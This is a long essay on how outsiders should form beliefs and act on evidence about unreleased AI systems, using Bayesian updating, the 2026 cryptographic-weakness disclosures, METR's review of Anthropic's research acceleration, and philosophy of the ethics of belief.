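The clearest test of whether prediction markets or panels forecast AI better would score both on the same questions, with the same wording, on the same day. The nearest comparison covers all topics together. In Dominus's analysis of ForecastBench, 442 entrants scored worse than the market price they had seen, and even the superforecasters' median did not clearly beat it. That suggests markets are hard to beat in general, but this may be less true for AI, because most contracts on AI attract less money and attention than contracts on elections and football.

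A fair test of the panel against the market on AI questions alone would take a long time. Suppose the market price always equals the true probability and the panel's forecast is off by d. The panel's expected Brier penalty is then higher by d², but on questions near 50 percent, the difference on each question has a standard deviation of about d. It therefore takes 4/d² independent questions for the average difference to be twice its standard error. If the panel is typically off by 10 percentage points, that is 400 questions. LEAP asks five or six a month, so the test would take more than five years even if every question resolved immediately and the outcomes were independent.

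Forecasts about single contests can be checked much sooner. In August, Kalshi's traders gave Anthropic nearly a 60 percent chance of having the top coding model on 31 December, while the panel of eight experts gave it 35 percent. If Anthropic is on top that morning, the traders will have given the correct outcome about 1.7 times the probability that the experts did. If it isn't, the experts will have given the correct outcome about 1.6 times the probability that the traders did.

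## What to believe and do before the evidence arrives

An *unreleased system* is an AI model that its developer has but outsiders cannot yet use or test. Its capabilities already exist, but the developer controls most of the evidence about them. Outsiders may still have to form beliefs about the system and sometimes pay for protection against it.

### What outsiders have to go on

The easiest evidence to get is the trend in released models. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues estimate, and a laboratory has had its best model for three months, that model's horizon is probably about 1.8 times that of the best public one. But this extrapolation fails when progress changes pace. In May 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI progress might be speeding up but that it was too early to tell. By November, according to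 Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), someone who looked only at public models could still explain the recent gains as a single jump, but data on Anthropic's internal models made that explanation hard to sustain.

The developer knows most, but it may gain by exaggerating or by keeping quiet. Its statements are more informative when a false one would be expensive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points to the document Anthropic filed with regulators before selling shares to the public, in which the company said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. Investors can sue a company that misleads them in such a filing. But the risk of lawsuits also encourages lawyers to list every danger they can think of, so a warning there is weaker evidence than a boast would be.

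Outsiders can also use leaks, market prices and reports from assessors the developer has given access. But an anonymous source may have a hidden motive, a price reflects many beliefs at once, and an assessor has usually seen only what the developer agreed to show.

### Updating on an interested party's claim

Suppose an outsider gives a 20 percent chance that an unreleased model has some capability, and the developer then announces that it does. She thinks the developer would make this announcement with probability 0.9 if the capability were real. If it weren't, she thinks the developer might still announce it, through error, exaggeration or dishonesty, with probability 0.3. By Bayes' theorem, her credence should become

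(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.43.

The calculation is easier in odds. She starts at 1 to 4, and the announcement is three times as likely if the capability is real as if it isn't, so she ends at 3 to 4. The developer's interest in the matter lowers that ratio, but the announcement would be worthless as evidence only if the developer were equally likely to make it whether or not the capability was real.

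Now an independent body examines the model and confirms the claim. If the body had an 80 percent chance of confirming the claim if the capability is real and a 5 percent chance if it isn't, its confirmation multiplies her odds by 16. The odds become 12 to 1, and her credence rises to 92 percent.

If the second body is only repeating what the developer told it, her credence should stay at 43 percent, because the body would have confirmed a false announcement just as readily as a true one. She often won't know whether it is, so let k be the chance that the body is only repeating the announcement. The probability that it confirms is then k + 0.8(1 − k) if the capability is real and k + 0.05(1 − k) if it isn't.

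| Chance that the second body only repeats the first | Confirmation multiplies the odds by | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 | 92% |
| 10% | 5.7 | 81% |
| 25% | 3.0 | 69% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 56% |
| 100% | 1 | 43% |

Even a one-in-ten chance that an organisation repeated a claim without checking it makes its confirmation much less reliable. An organisation that really checks hardly ever confirms a false claim, so more than two-thirds of the false confirmations would come from cases where it didn't check. It is therefore worth asking how each organisation came to its opinion before counting how many agree.

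A developer's silence is also evidence. With the same numbers, the outsider's credence would fall from 20 to about 3 percent if no announcement came. A drop this large depends on the developer nearly always announcing what it has, which is implausible for a capability that would help criminals or competitors.

### The undisclosed weaknesses in cryptography

On 2 December 2026, three US agencies said that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that one of them, the National Security Agency, urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to *post-quantum* methods. These methods run on ordinary computers and should resist attack even by a large quantum computer. The next day, Ollie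 Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

The information behind these apparently separate confirmations seems to have passed along one chain. The companies told the US government, and Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. When asked who had made the discovery, Whitehouse referred the question to the NSA. He did not say whether British cryptographers had checked the mathematics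 or accepted an American assessment. If an outsider thought there was a 25 percent chance that the NCSC had only passed on what it heard, her figure from the table would be 69 percent instead of 92.

That is too low for this case, and there is little reason to doubt that the weaknesses exist. The NSA employs many mathematicians who could check such a result, and it would hardly have issued a public warning without doing so. The companies' plans also suggest that they believe it. They had expected to take several years to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, which will take engineers away from other work.

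It is much harder to say how serious they are. On 3 December the cryptographer Eamonn Postlethwaite, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, gave three possible explanations. Someone might have found a better way to solve the mathematical problems on which present cryptography relies, using either ordinary computers or quantum computers. Or someone might have improved error correction in quantum computers, so that a smaller machine could do the job. He said that nothing public made any of these more or less plausible. Two days later, the companies said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. This counts against improved error correction as the explanation, since error correction concerns how to build the computer.

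bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a Financial Times report in which two people familiar with the matter said the research had not broken RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. On its own, this is weak evidence, because people who wanted to calm the markets might have said the same even if the research had broken it. But the NSA's guidance suggests RSA with a longer, 3,072-bit key as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change. The agency probably wouldn't recommend this if it knew of an attack that broke RSA outright, although it might if the attack only weakened shorter keys.

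Bitcoin relies on cryptography to protect its owners' coins, but the fall in its price adds less evidence of a threat to that cryptography than its size suggests. *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the price dropped by more than 10 percent on 3 December, to under $51,000. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026) puts it two days later at about half its level of 4 November. If a successful attack would make Bitcoin worthless and nothing else had changed, a 10 percent drop would mean that investors thought its chance of survival had fallen by a tenth. However, more than half of the fall since 4 November came before 3 December. The price may also reflect doubts about how quickly Bitcoin can upgrade its cryptography. One analyst called it a prediction market on whether developers would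 do so before quantum computers arrived, and Standard Chartered halved its forecast for 2027 partly because it feared that a network with no central authority would upgrade slowly. Most traders had read the same public statements as everyone else, so someone who had already updated on those statements would be counting them twice if she updated again on the price.

Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. An attack that recovers secret keys is easy to check, since anyone with the code can run it. A developer could also prove that it had such an attack without publishing it. An outsider would create a pair of keys and send the developer the public one, and the developer would send back the private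 one. This wouldn't work for a weakness that is still theoretical, and criminals would learn from a successful demonstration that the attack was worth looking for.

### Research acceleration at Anthropic

METR had more access when it studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. From August to October 2026, its staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR neither asked nor got to try those models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. But METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted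 most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster.

The published evidence supports a speed-up but doesn't establish how large it is. The scores of Anthropic's models on a composite of many benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. Being more confident in a doubling than the published evidence justifies requires trusting METR's judgement of the evidence it couldn't show.

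Some facts about how METR works are relevant to that trust. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no money from Anthropic, only free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

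METR's willingness to disagree with Anthropic is a better reason to trust it, since an assessor that always agreed would also confirm false claims. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) accepted the company's conclusion about automated research because other evidence supported it, but said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It found, for example, that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

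Even so, METR's report isn't fully independent of Anthropic, because the company supplied the data and could refuse individual requests. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. If the data was misleading, both organisations could have reached the wrong conclusion. The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report suggest that, if anything, the company had been understating the speed-up. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, it put its central estimate just under 2 and called a higher figure plausible.

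Readers reacted very differently to METR's report. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the redacted evidence, called the report the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years. She argued that AI must be speeding up individual researchers far more than twofold. In a simple version of her model, half of progress comes from more computing power and half from better algorithms. If computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, since (1 + 3)/2 = 2. If researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, tripling that rate takes nine times as much work. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra's best guess for the speedup was about tenfold.

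In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold, which Cotra thought matched the model's estimate surprisingly well. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence. The model also magnifies any error in its starting figure, the speed-up in overall progress. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, algorithms need to improve 1.8 times as fast, which takes just over three times as much work.

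Zvi Mowshowitz changed his beliefs only slightly, because people inside the laboratories had been saying for months that progress was speeding up. Both reactions can be reasonable. If METR's report is ten times as likely if the speed-up is real than if it isn't, someone who thought the speed-up had a 30 percent chance of being real should move to 81 percent, while someone already at 90 percent should move only to 99. Mowshowitz adds that anyone who made a large update had probably made a mistake beforehand. That seems too harsh, since the earlier statements came mostly from people with a stake in the matter, and it was sensible to discount them until somebody else had looked at the data.

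### One number, a range or no judgement

All these calculations need a starting credence and several likelihoods that nobody has measured. The outsider could defend a starting credence of 5 or 40 percent about as well as one of 20 percent. Philosophers disagree about what a rational person should do when her evidence is this thin.

One view is that she should always have a precise credence, however rough the reasoning behind it. Adam Elga defends this view in "Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp" (2010). With a precise credence, she can always work out which bets to take and which precautions to buy. She can still record that she would change it easily.

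The main objection to a precise credence is that it implies opinions the evidence can't support. James Joyce gives an example in "A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making" (2010). Suppose someone knows nothing about a coin's bias and spreads her credence evenly over every possible bias. She must then think that the chance of fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses is exactly 17/101, which is very slightly higher than the chance of rolling a one with a fair die. Complete ignorance about the coin doesn't seem to justify such a fine comparison.

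Joyce argues that such a person should have a set of credences instead, and update each one when evidence arrives. If the outsider's prior ranges from 5 to 40 percent, the developer's announcement and a truly independent confirmation raise it to between 72 and 97 percent. Good evidence therefore makes the choice of prior matter less.

Elga objects to ranges of credences by imagining someone whose credence in a claim runs from 10 to 80 percent and who is offered two bets, one after the other. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. The first bet has an expected loss at the top of her range, and the second has one at the bottom, so many rules for choosing with a range allow her to refuse both. But taking both would have earned her $5 for certain. She could avoid the mistake by treating the two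 offers as one decision. Elga replies that once the bettor has refused the first bet, the second has the same prospects as if the first had never been offered, so it is odd for the earlier refusal to constrain her.

A third option is to suspend judgement. Jane Friedman's "Suspended Judgment" (2013) argues that this is an attitude towards a question, not just the absence of a belief. In related work, she denies that it amounts to having a middling credence. Someone who can suspend judgement about each of ten unrelated claims can presumably also suspend judgement about whether all ten are true. But if they give each claim a credence of 0.5, their credence that all ten are true is about one in a thousand.

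Suspending judgement is a problem because people still have to act. A bank that does nothing about its encryption this year makes the same choice as a bank that thinks the danger is small, even if its managers say they are keeping an open mind. Friedman can answer that a person may suspend judgement and still have credences that guide her actions. This is a good answer, but it leaves open whether those credences should be precise.

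In practice, the dispute matters only when the range includes the credence at which the best action changes. If protection is worth buying at any credence above 10 percent, it is worth buying at every credence in a range of 72 to 97 percent. With a range of 5 to 40 percent, a person who has to choose will need either a best guess or a rule, such as preparing for the worst credence in the range. Postlethwaite's comments on the cryptographic weaknesses are a sensible example of suspending judgement. He favoured none of his three explanations but pointed out that all of them were consistent with moving to post-quantum cryptography.

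### When to wait for more evidence

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, on average, free evidence never makes a decision worse. Suppose protection against a threat costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100, and someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the threat is real. If she must choose now, she should buy the protection, because 10 is less than the expected loss of 20.

Suppose she can hear from the independent body described earlier before deciding, at no cost. The chance that it will confirm the threat is 20 percent (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05). If it does, her credence would rise to 80 percent, and she would pay 10 for protection. If it doesn't, her credence would fall to 5 percent, and she would go without protection at an expected loss of 5. Her average cost is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6, which is 4 less than before. Free evidence can't raise her average cost, because she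 could always ignore it, and it lowers the cost whenever some possible result would change her choice.

The theorem assumes that she will reason correctly about the evidence and that she loses nothing by getting it. It also assumes that she has a single credence. If she has a range instead, evidence can widen it. Suppose she is sure that a coin is fair and has a range of 10 to 90 percent for an unrelated claim. She then learns only that the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true. Her credence in heads spreads from exactly 50 percent to the same range of 10 to 90 percent. She might prefer not to learn this before betting on the coin, which is another awkward result for ranges.

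Waiting is rarely free. Suppose the question will settle itself in a month, but a real threat has a 30 percent chance of striking before then. If she waits, her expected cost is

0.2 × (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10) = 7.4,

so waiting is better than paying 10 now. If the chance of an early strike is 50 percent, waiting costs 0.2 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10) = 11, and she should act now. The two choices cost the same when that chance is 44 percent. This break-even point depends heavily on her credence. At 43 percent, where the developer's announcement alone would put her, she should wait only if the chance of an early strike is below about 15 percent. At 92 percent, it has to be below about 1 percent.

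The calculation also assumes that the evidence will arrive, but a company may never publish what it has redacted. Suppose the chance of an early strike is 30 percent, and the chance that a month's wait will settle the question is 50 percent. If the question is still open after a month and no strike has occurred, her credence in the threat will still be about 15 percent, so she will buy the protection anyway. Her expected cost of waiting therefore rises from 7.4 to 11.4. She should wait only if she thinks the evidence is at least 68 percent likely to arrive.

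These considerations explain how the US agencies could deny an immediate threat and also call for immediate action. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. If a spy copies a file that has to stay secret for twenty years, stronger encryption next year can't protect that copy. An organisation with such files therefore gives spies more to copy every month it waits, even if nobody can read the files yet. Someone who only wants to shop safely online has much less to lose by waiting. According to Whitehouse, people who use reputable services and devices with automatic updates will get the new protection without doing anything.

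### The evidence dilemma

Governments face the same choice on a larger scale. The *International AI Safety Report*, first published in January 2025 by a large group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early on limited evidence, their measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective. If they wait for strong evidence, a fast advance may leave them no time to prepare. The report adds that companies often share little about their systems, especially before release.

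Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who are sceptical of many claims about AI, object to basing policy on numbers like the ones above. In "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy" (2024), they argue that forecasters have no suitable set of past cases and no tested theory for estimating the chance that AI will cause human extinction. The earlier example supports their concern. If the credence were 2 percent instead of 20, protection would cost five times as much as the expected loss, and nobody can tell which of those credences is right for an event like extinction. Their objection is weaker for cryptography, where the experts agree on the remedy and organisations can estimate its cost.

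In "Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that demanding a high standard of proof before regulating can keep governments ignorant, because the companies that hold the evidence have little reason to produce or share it until someone makes them. Tobacco and oil companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for decades. Casper and colleagues therefore want early regulation to focus on producing evidence, for example by requiring companies to report incidents and give independent assessors access.

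The waiting example shows when an investigation is worth its cost. With a 50 percent chance of an early strike, acting now costs 10 and waiting a month costs 11. Suppose an investigation costing 2 would settle the question in about a week, reducing the chance of a strike in the meantime to 15 percent. The expected cost is then 2 + 0.2 × (0.15 × 100 + 0.85 × 10) = 6.7, which is lower than either alternative.

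Much of the evidence about Anthropic's research already exists, so an investigation could be quick. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep information from other AI developers, and officials could read the information in confidence.

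## The ethics of belief about unreleased AI systems

An outsider who misjudges an unreleased system may waste money or fail to protect herself. She may also wrong people who act on what she says. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether a person can do wrong just by believing something. Almost none of them had AI in mind, so applying their arguments to statements such as "this model is dangerous" and "this model is hype" takes a further step.

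OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019. It released a small version but held back the full one because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused the company of hyping the model and spreading fear while preventing others from reproducing its work. OpenAI released the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

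### Clifford's rule and James's reply

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician William Clifford describes a shipowner who doubts that his old ship can survive another voyage. Repairs would be expensive, so he tells himself that the ship has always come home and that Providence will protect the emigrants on board. He comes to believe sincerely that the ship is safe. It sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the passengers' deaths because his evidence gave him no right to his belief. He would be just as guilty, Clifford says, if the ship had arrived safely. Clifford concludes that it is always wrong, for anyone, to believe anything on insufficient evidence.

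Clifford's other story is closer to the position of most people who talk about AI. A group of agitators publicly accuse respected citizens of stealing children to teach them a new religion. An official inquiry clears the accused, and the agitators could easily have learned the truth themselves. Clifford says the agitators would have been no more honourable if the charges had been true.

By this standard, GPT-2's harmless release does not show who was entitled to an opinion in February 2019. A critic who had tested the small version had some grounds for calling the full one hype, while someone who simply distrusted OpenAI had none, even though events favoured him. But Clifford's agitators could have found out the truth by asking, whereas most outsiders could not have tested the full model. Clifford says that a man who has no time to study a question should have no time to believe, so his rule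 seems to leave these outsiders with no belief either way.

Clifford also considers the objection that only the shipowner's action was wrong. He agrees that even a man who is certain his ship is sound should have it inspected. But he thinks someone who already holds a belief, or wants to, can't investigate it fairly. He adds that careless believers encourage other people to lie to them. This seems true of AI news, where readers who share every dramatic rumour about a laboratory give people a reason to start more.

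Clifford's rule still allows people to act on a possibility without believing it. In many cases, he writes, "it is our duty to act upon probabilities", partly because acting produces evidence that might later justify a belief. A bank can therefore replace its encryption without believing that anyone has broken it.

The American philosopher William James replied to Clifford in *The Will to Believe* (1896). He says that we have two duties, to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that Clifford cares only about the second. James compares him to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound. When the evidence can't settle a question, James allows our hopes and fears to settle it, provided that we face what he calls a genuine option, in which both answers seem possible to us, the matter is important, and we can't avoid choosing. He gives the example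 of a man who waits for proof that a woman would make a perfect wife, and so loses her as surely as if he had married someone else.

James's permission covers only part of the AI debate. He says that facts about nature don't depend on what we think, and that we can nearly always suspend judgement about them until the evidence comes. An unreleased model's abilities are facts of this kind. The bank has to decide what to do about its encryption, but it can do that without deciding whether to believe that the model is dangerous.

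James is more persuasive about facts that depend on trust. He says a few robbers can loot a whole train because each passenger expects that anyone who resists will be shot before the others help. If all the passengers believed the others would resist too, nobody would try to rob a train. Similarly, an AI company that is sure its rivals would ignore a pause will never propose one, and its pessimism will then seem correct. James's argument may justify some faith that other people will cooperate, but not that a particular model is safe.

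### Why credences only soften the conflict

Both men wrote mainly about belief as something a person either has or lacks. In *Belief, credence, and moral encroachment*, Fritz and Jackson (2021) describe a belief as a settled commitment to a claim's truth, whereas a credence between 0 and 1 keeps other possibilities open. An outsider who thinks there is a 15 percent chance that a model could help a novice build a weapon doesn't have to call the model dangerous or dismiss it as hype.

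Someone with the right credence still has to decide what to do. Fritz and Jackson update the shipowner's story with a shipbuilder whose evidence makes it 85 percent likely that her ship is seaworthy. Her credence should be 0.85, but she would be wrong to send passengers out on the ship. If an unseaworthy ship would certainly sink and kill all 300 people aboard, the expected number of deaths is 45. People can also deceive themselves about credences. Clifford's shipowner could have lowered his estimate of the chance of sinking from 30 percent to 2 percent by thinking about Providence, and he would have been no less at fault.

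### How much evidence a statement needs

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argues that scientists can't decide whether to accept a hypothesis without judging how bad a mistake would be. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. They should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner wonders how confident the Manhattan Project's scientists were that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was confident enough.

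The philosopher Carl Hempel called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas explains that a stricter test produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers. Only a better test, such as one with a larger sample, can reduce both errors at once.

Suppose a well-known researcher can call an AI model dangerous, call it harmless, or leave the question open and publish her credence, p, that it is dangerous. A false alarm does 10 units of harm, because it frightens people and wastes money. Wrongly calling the model harmless does 100, because people go unprotected. Leaving the question open does 1, because people respond more slowly to a probability than to a plain statement. Calling the model dangerous does less expected harm than leaving the question open when 10(1 − p) is below 1, so p must be above 90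 percent. Calling it harmless does less when 100p is below 1, so she must be more than 99 percent sure that it is harmless.

| Harm from leaving the question open | Credence needed to say "it is dangerous" | Credence needed to say "it is hype" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 2 | 80% | 98% |
| 5 | 50% | 95% |

The top row resembles Clifford's view, and the required credence falls as waiting becomes more harmful, which was James's concern. But these thresholds depend on what the speaker values. Someone who thinks a false alarm does 100 units of harm and false reassurance does 10 would swap the 90 and 99 percent in the top row. Two researchers with the same credence can therefore make opposite public statements, and an observer who infers their credences from those statements will get both wrong.

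The decision model also has a flaw, because it would require the researcher to call the AI system dangerous at a credence of just over 10 percent if leaving the question open did 9 units of harm. In *An argument for moral evidentialism*, Weber (2024) holds that we morally must not assert what our evidence does not suggest. That limit seems right. The researcher can still warn people honestly by saying that there is a one-in-ten chance of serious danger and that they should prepare now.

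Critics of Rudner say that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide what to do. Rudner replies that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct, so she has still judged how much evidence is enough. This is true, but it doesn't show that the harms of being wrong matter as much as they do when she accepts a hypothesis outright. A reader can weigh a reported 30 percent chance of danger against her own circumstances, which she can't do if the report only calls the system "dangerous".

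Douglas has a better reply to the philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin, who argued that scientists need not consider the consequences of errors because those are the responsibility of the people who use the results. She answers that people treat scientists as authorities, and that scientists also take risks when they choose methods and classify data, before anyone else sees a result. A policymaker who read only the conclusion of Anthropic's February risk report, for example, could not have corrected for the missing survey answer that the company counted as a "no".

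Philosophers still dispute whether scientists can assess risks without making value judgments. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, defends value-neutral risk assessment and argues that the case against it relies on a poor model of how scientists reason. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument was flawed but defends his conclusion that scientists make value judgments, in the case of those who advise governments. Someone who has to rate an AI system's risk as "low" or "moderate" is in a similar position to these advisors. If her evidence falls near the boundary, she has to consider which mistake would be worse, and she should publish the probability behind her rating if she can.

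### Moral encroachment

Rudner and Douglas discuss what scientists accept and report. *Moral encroachment* is the view that moral considerations can also affect whether a belief is justified. Fritz's *Moral Encroachment and Reasons of the Wrong Kind* gives the example of Ava and César, who each vaguely remember parking legally. If Ava is wrong, she may get a written warning. If César is wrong, a murderous traffic officer will kill five people. They have the same evidence, but perhaps only Ava knows that she parked legally.

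In the AI equivalent, a student and a hospital's head of security read the same sceptical article about an unreleased hacking model. On this view, the student may be justified in believing that the model is hype while the head of security is not, because patients could die if she relied on that belief and was wrong.

Fritz calls this version *moderate*, because the moral facts concern what someone might do. He defends it by arguing that to believe something is to adopt a policy of treating it as true in later reasoning, and César should not adopt that policy. He rejects the *radical* version, which says that a belief can lose its justification because it is itself morally bad. Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder defend radical encroachment with cases such as a recovering alcoholic who comes home smelling of wine that a colleague spilled. Her partner concludes that she is drinking again, and the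 belief hurts her even if he never acts on it. Similarly, an AI company's safety staff might feel wronged by people who believe that their warnings are marketing.

The main objection is that these views blame a belief for faults in something related to it. Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, argue that moral rules apply to beliefs only indirectly, through actions such as failing to ask for an explanation. They also imagine that the partner's credence rises from 0.1 to 0.8 without becoming a full belief. The woman would be almost as hurt, but few philosophers want to say that he should ignore relevant evidence when setting his credence. Fritz and Jackson likewise argue that anyone who accepts radical encroachment on belief should also accept it on credence, and they lean towards rejecting both. Stephanie Leary gives a simpler account of the high-stakes cases.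 She argues that the stakes give people a practical reason to withhold belief but don't change the strength of their evidence.

Forecasters have a strong practical reason to keep moral stakes out of their credences about AI. Suppose the evidence supports a 10 percent chance of a disaster that would do 100 units of harm, but a forecaster reports 30 percent because the disaster would be so terrible. A government that multiplies her number by the harm will expect a loss of 30 units instead of 10, because it has counted the harm twice. A hospital's head of security, who has more at stake, can have the same credence as a student and still buy more protection.

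In *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, Gardiner also ties justification to evidence while taking the moral complaints seriously. Someone who dismisses a safety team's warning without reading it treats the team badly, whether or not the warning is correct.

### What outsiders owe their readers

Many philosophers hold that we should assert only what we know, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010). Outsiders rarely know whether an unreleased model is dangerous or overhyped, but they know roughly what they think and why. An outsider could therefore write, "I think there is about a 40 percent chance that it can do this. I'm relying on the company's announcement and haven't seen any tests." Her readers can then tell that she has no independent evidence.

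Anyone who passes on a rumour should say where she heard it and whether she tried to check it. If the rumour accuses a named person of lying or recklessness, Clifford's example of agitators who made false accusations without a fair inquiry is a good reason to ask that person first. An outsider who has bet against a company should disclose the bet before calling its model hype, because she stands to profit if people believe her.

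An author whose claim turns out to be wrong should publish a correction where the original readers will see it. Scott Alexander did this when he withdrew his claim to have won the bet on image generators, as did the Forecasting Research Institute when it corrected its account of rapid AI progress. Clifford would add that a lucky guess needs correcting too. Someone who claimed to know that a model was dangerous when she was only guessing should admit it, even if she later proves right.

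### When insiders should speak

Companies often have good reasons to ask employees to promise secrecy. For example, a leaked method for breaking encryption could help criminals more than the public. But a promise to protect a company's plans does not plausibly require silence about a serious danger to other people.

The philosopher Richard De George proposed a widely discussed test for whistleblowing in *Business Ethics* (1982). An employee may go public if the company's product will do serious harm, she has told her manager, and she has tried every channel inside the company without success. She is obliged to do so only if she also has documents that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think that going public will work. For AI, requiring her to try every internal channel may be too strict if the company is about to release a dangerous model. Requiring documents is also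 awkward, because taking them may be the most serious breach of confidentiality.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to let employees go public where no such process existed. They also said employees should avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily. This suggests telling a regulator before a newspaper, and describing a danger without explaining how to reproduce it.

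An insider who secretly bets on what she knows can't claim the same excuse, even though her bet may move a market price towards the truth. Her bet might raise the price from 20 to 25 cents, but those at risk, such as a hospital, would still need a warning to know what threatens them and what to fix. She also profits from the ignorance of the people on the other side of the bet, so she has a reason to keep the danger secret until she has finished buying. If she later warns the public, people will have reason to doubt her because of her stake.

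### Announcing what nobody can check

A developer may have excellent evidence about its own model and still treat the public badly by asking people to trust an announcement without seeing that evidence. The claim that a model is too dangerous to release can be both a warning and an advertisement, as GPT-2's critics complained. The developer resembles Clifford's shipowner more than any outsider does, because it can inspect what it owns and gains if people believe what it says.

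Demanding full disclosure would be wrong, because some evidence is itself dangerous. But a developer can describe what it tested, how sure it is, and what it has withheld and why. It can let an outside assessor try the model and publish any disagreement. It can also publish a *cryptographic hash* of its secret results, a short string that acts as a fingerprint of a document. If the developer later releases the document, anyone can check that it has not changed since the announcement. The hash proves when the developer made the claim, but not that the claim is true.

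A developer that can do none of this should usually give only the advice that people need. For example, it can urge banks to change their encryption without using the secret discovery to advertise its model. Silence can be worse than an unverifiable claim if people need time to protect themselves. But a company that announces only its flattering secret results misleads people even if everything it says is true.

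### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can change what it predicts. Suppose an AI accident has a 40 percent chance of happening if nobody publishes a forecast, and each 10 points in a published forecast lead governments to take precautions that cut the chance by 5 points. A forecaster who publishes 40 percent brings the chance down to 20, so her number is wrong as soon as people read it. The accurate forecast is the r that satisfies

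r = 0.4 − 0.5r,

which is about 27 percent. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a forecast of this kind, which remains correct after people react to it, exists under fairly general conditions.

Proper scoring rules no longer reward honesty here, because the proof that they do requires that the report not affect the event. The forecaster's expected Brier penalty is 2r² − 1.3r + 0.4, which is lowest when she reports 32.5 percent. Exaggerating the risk slightly lowers her expected penalty, because the extra precautions make the accident less likely and the outcome easier to predict.

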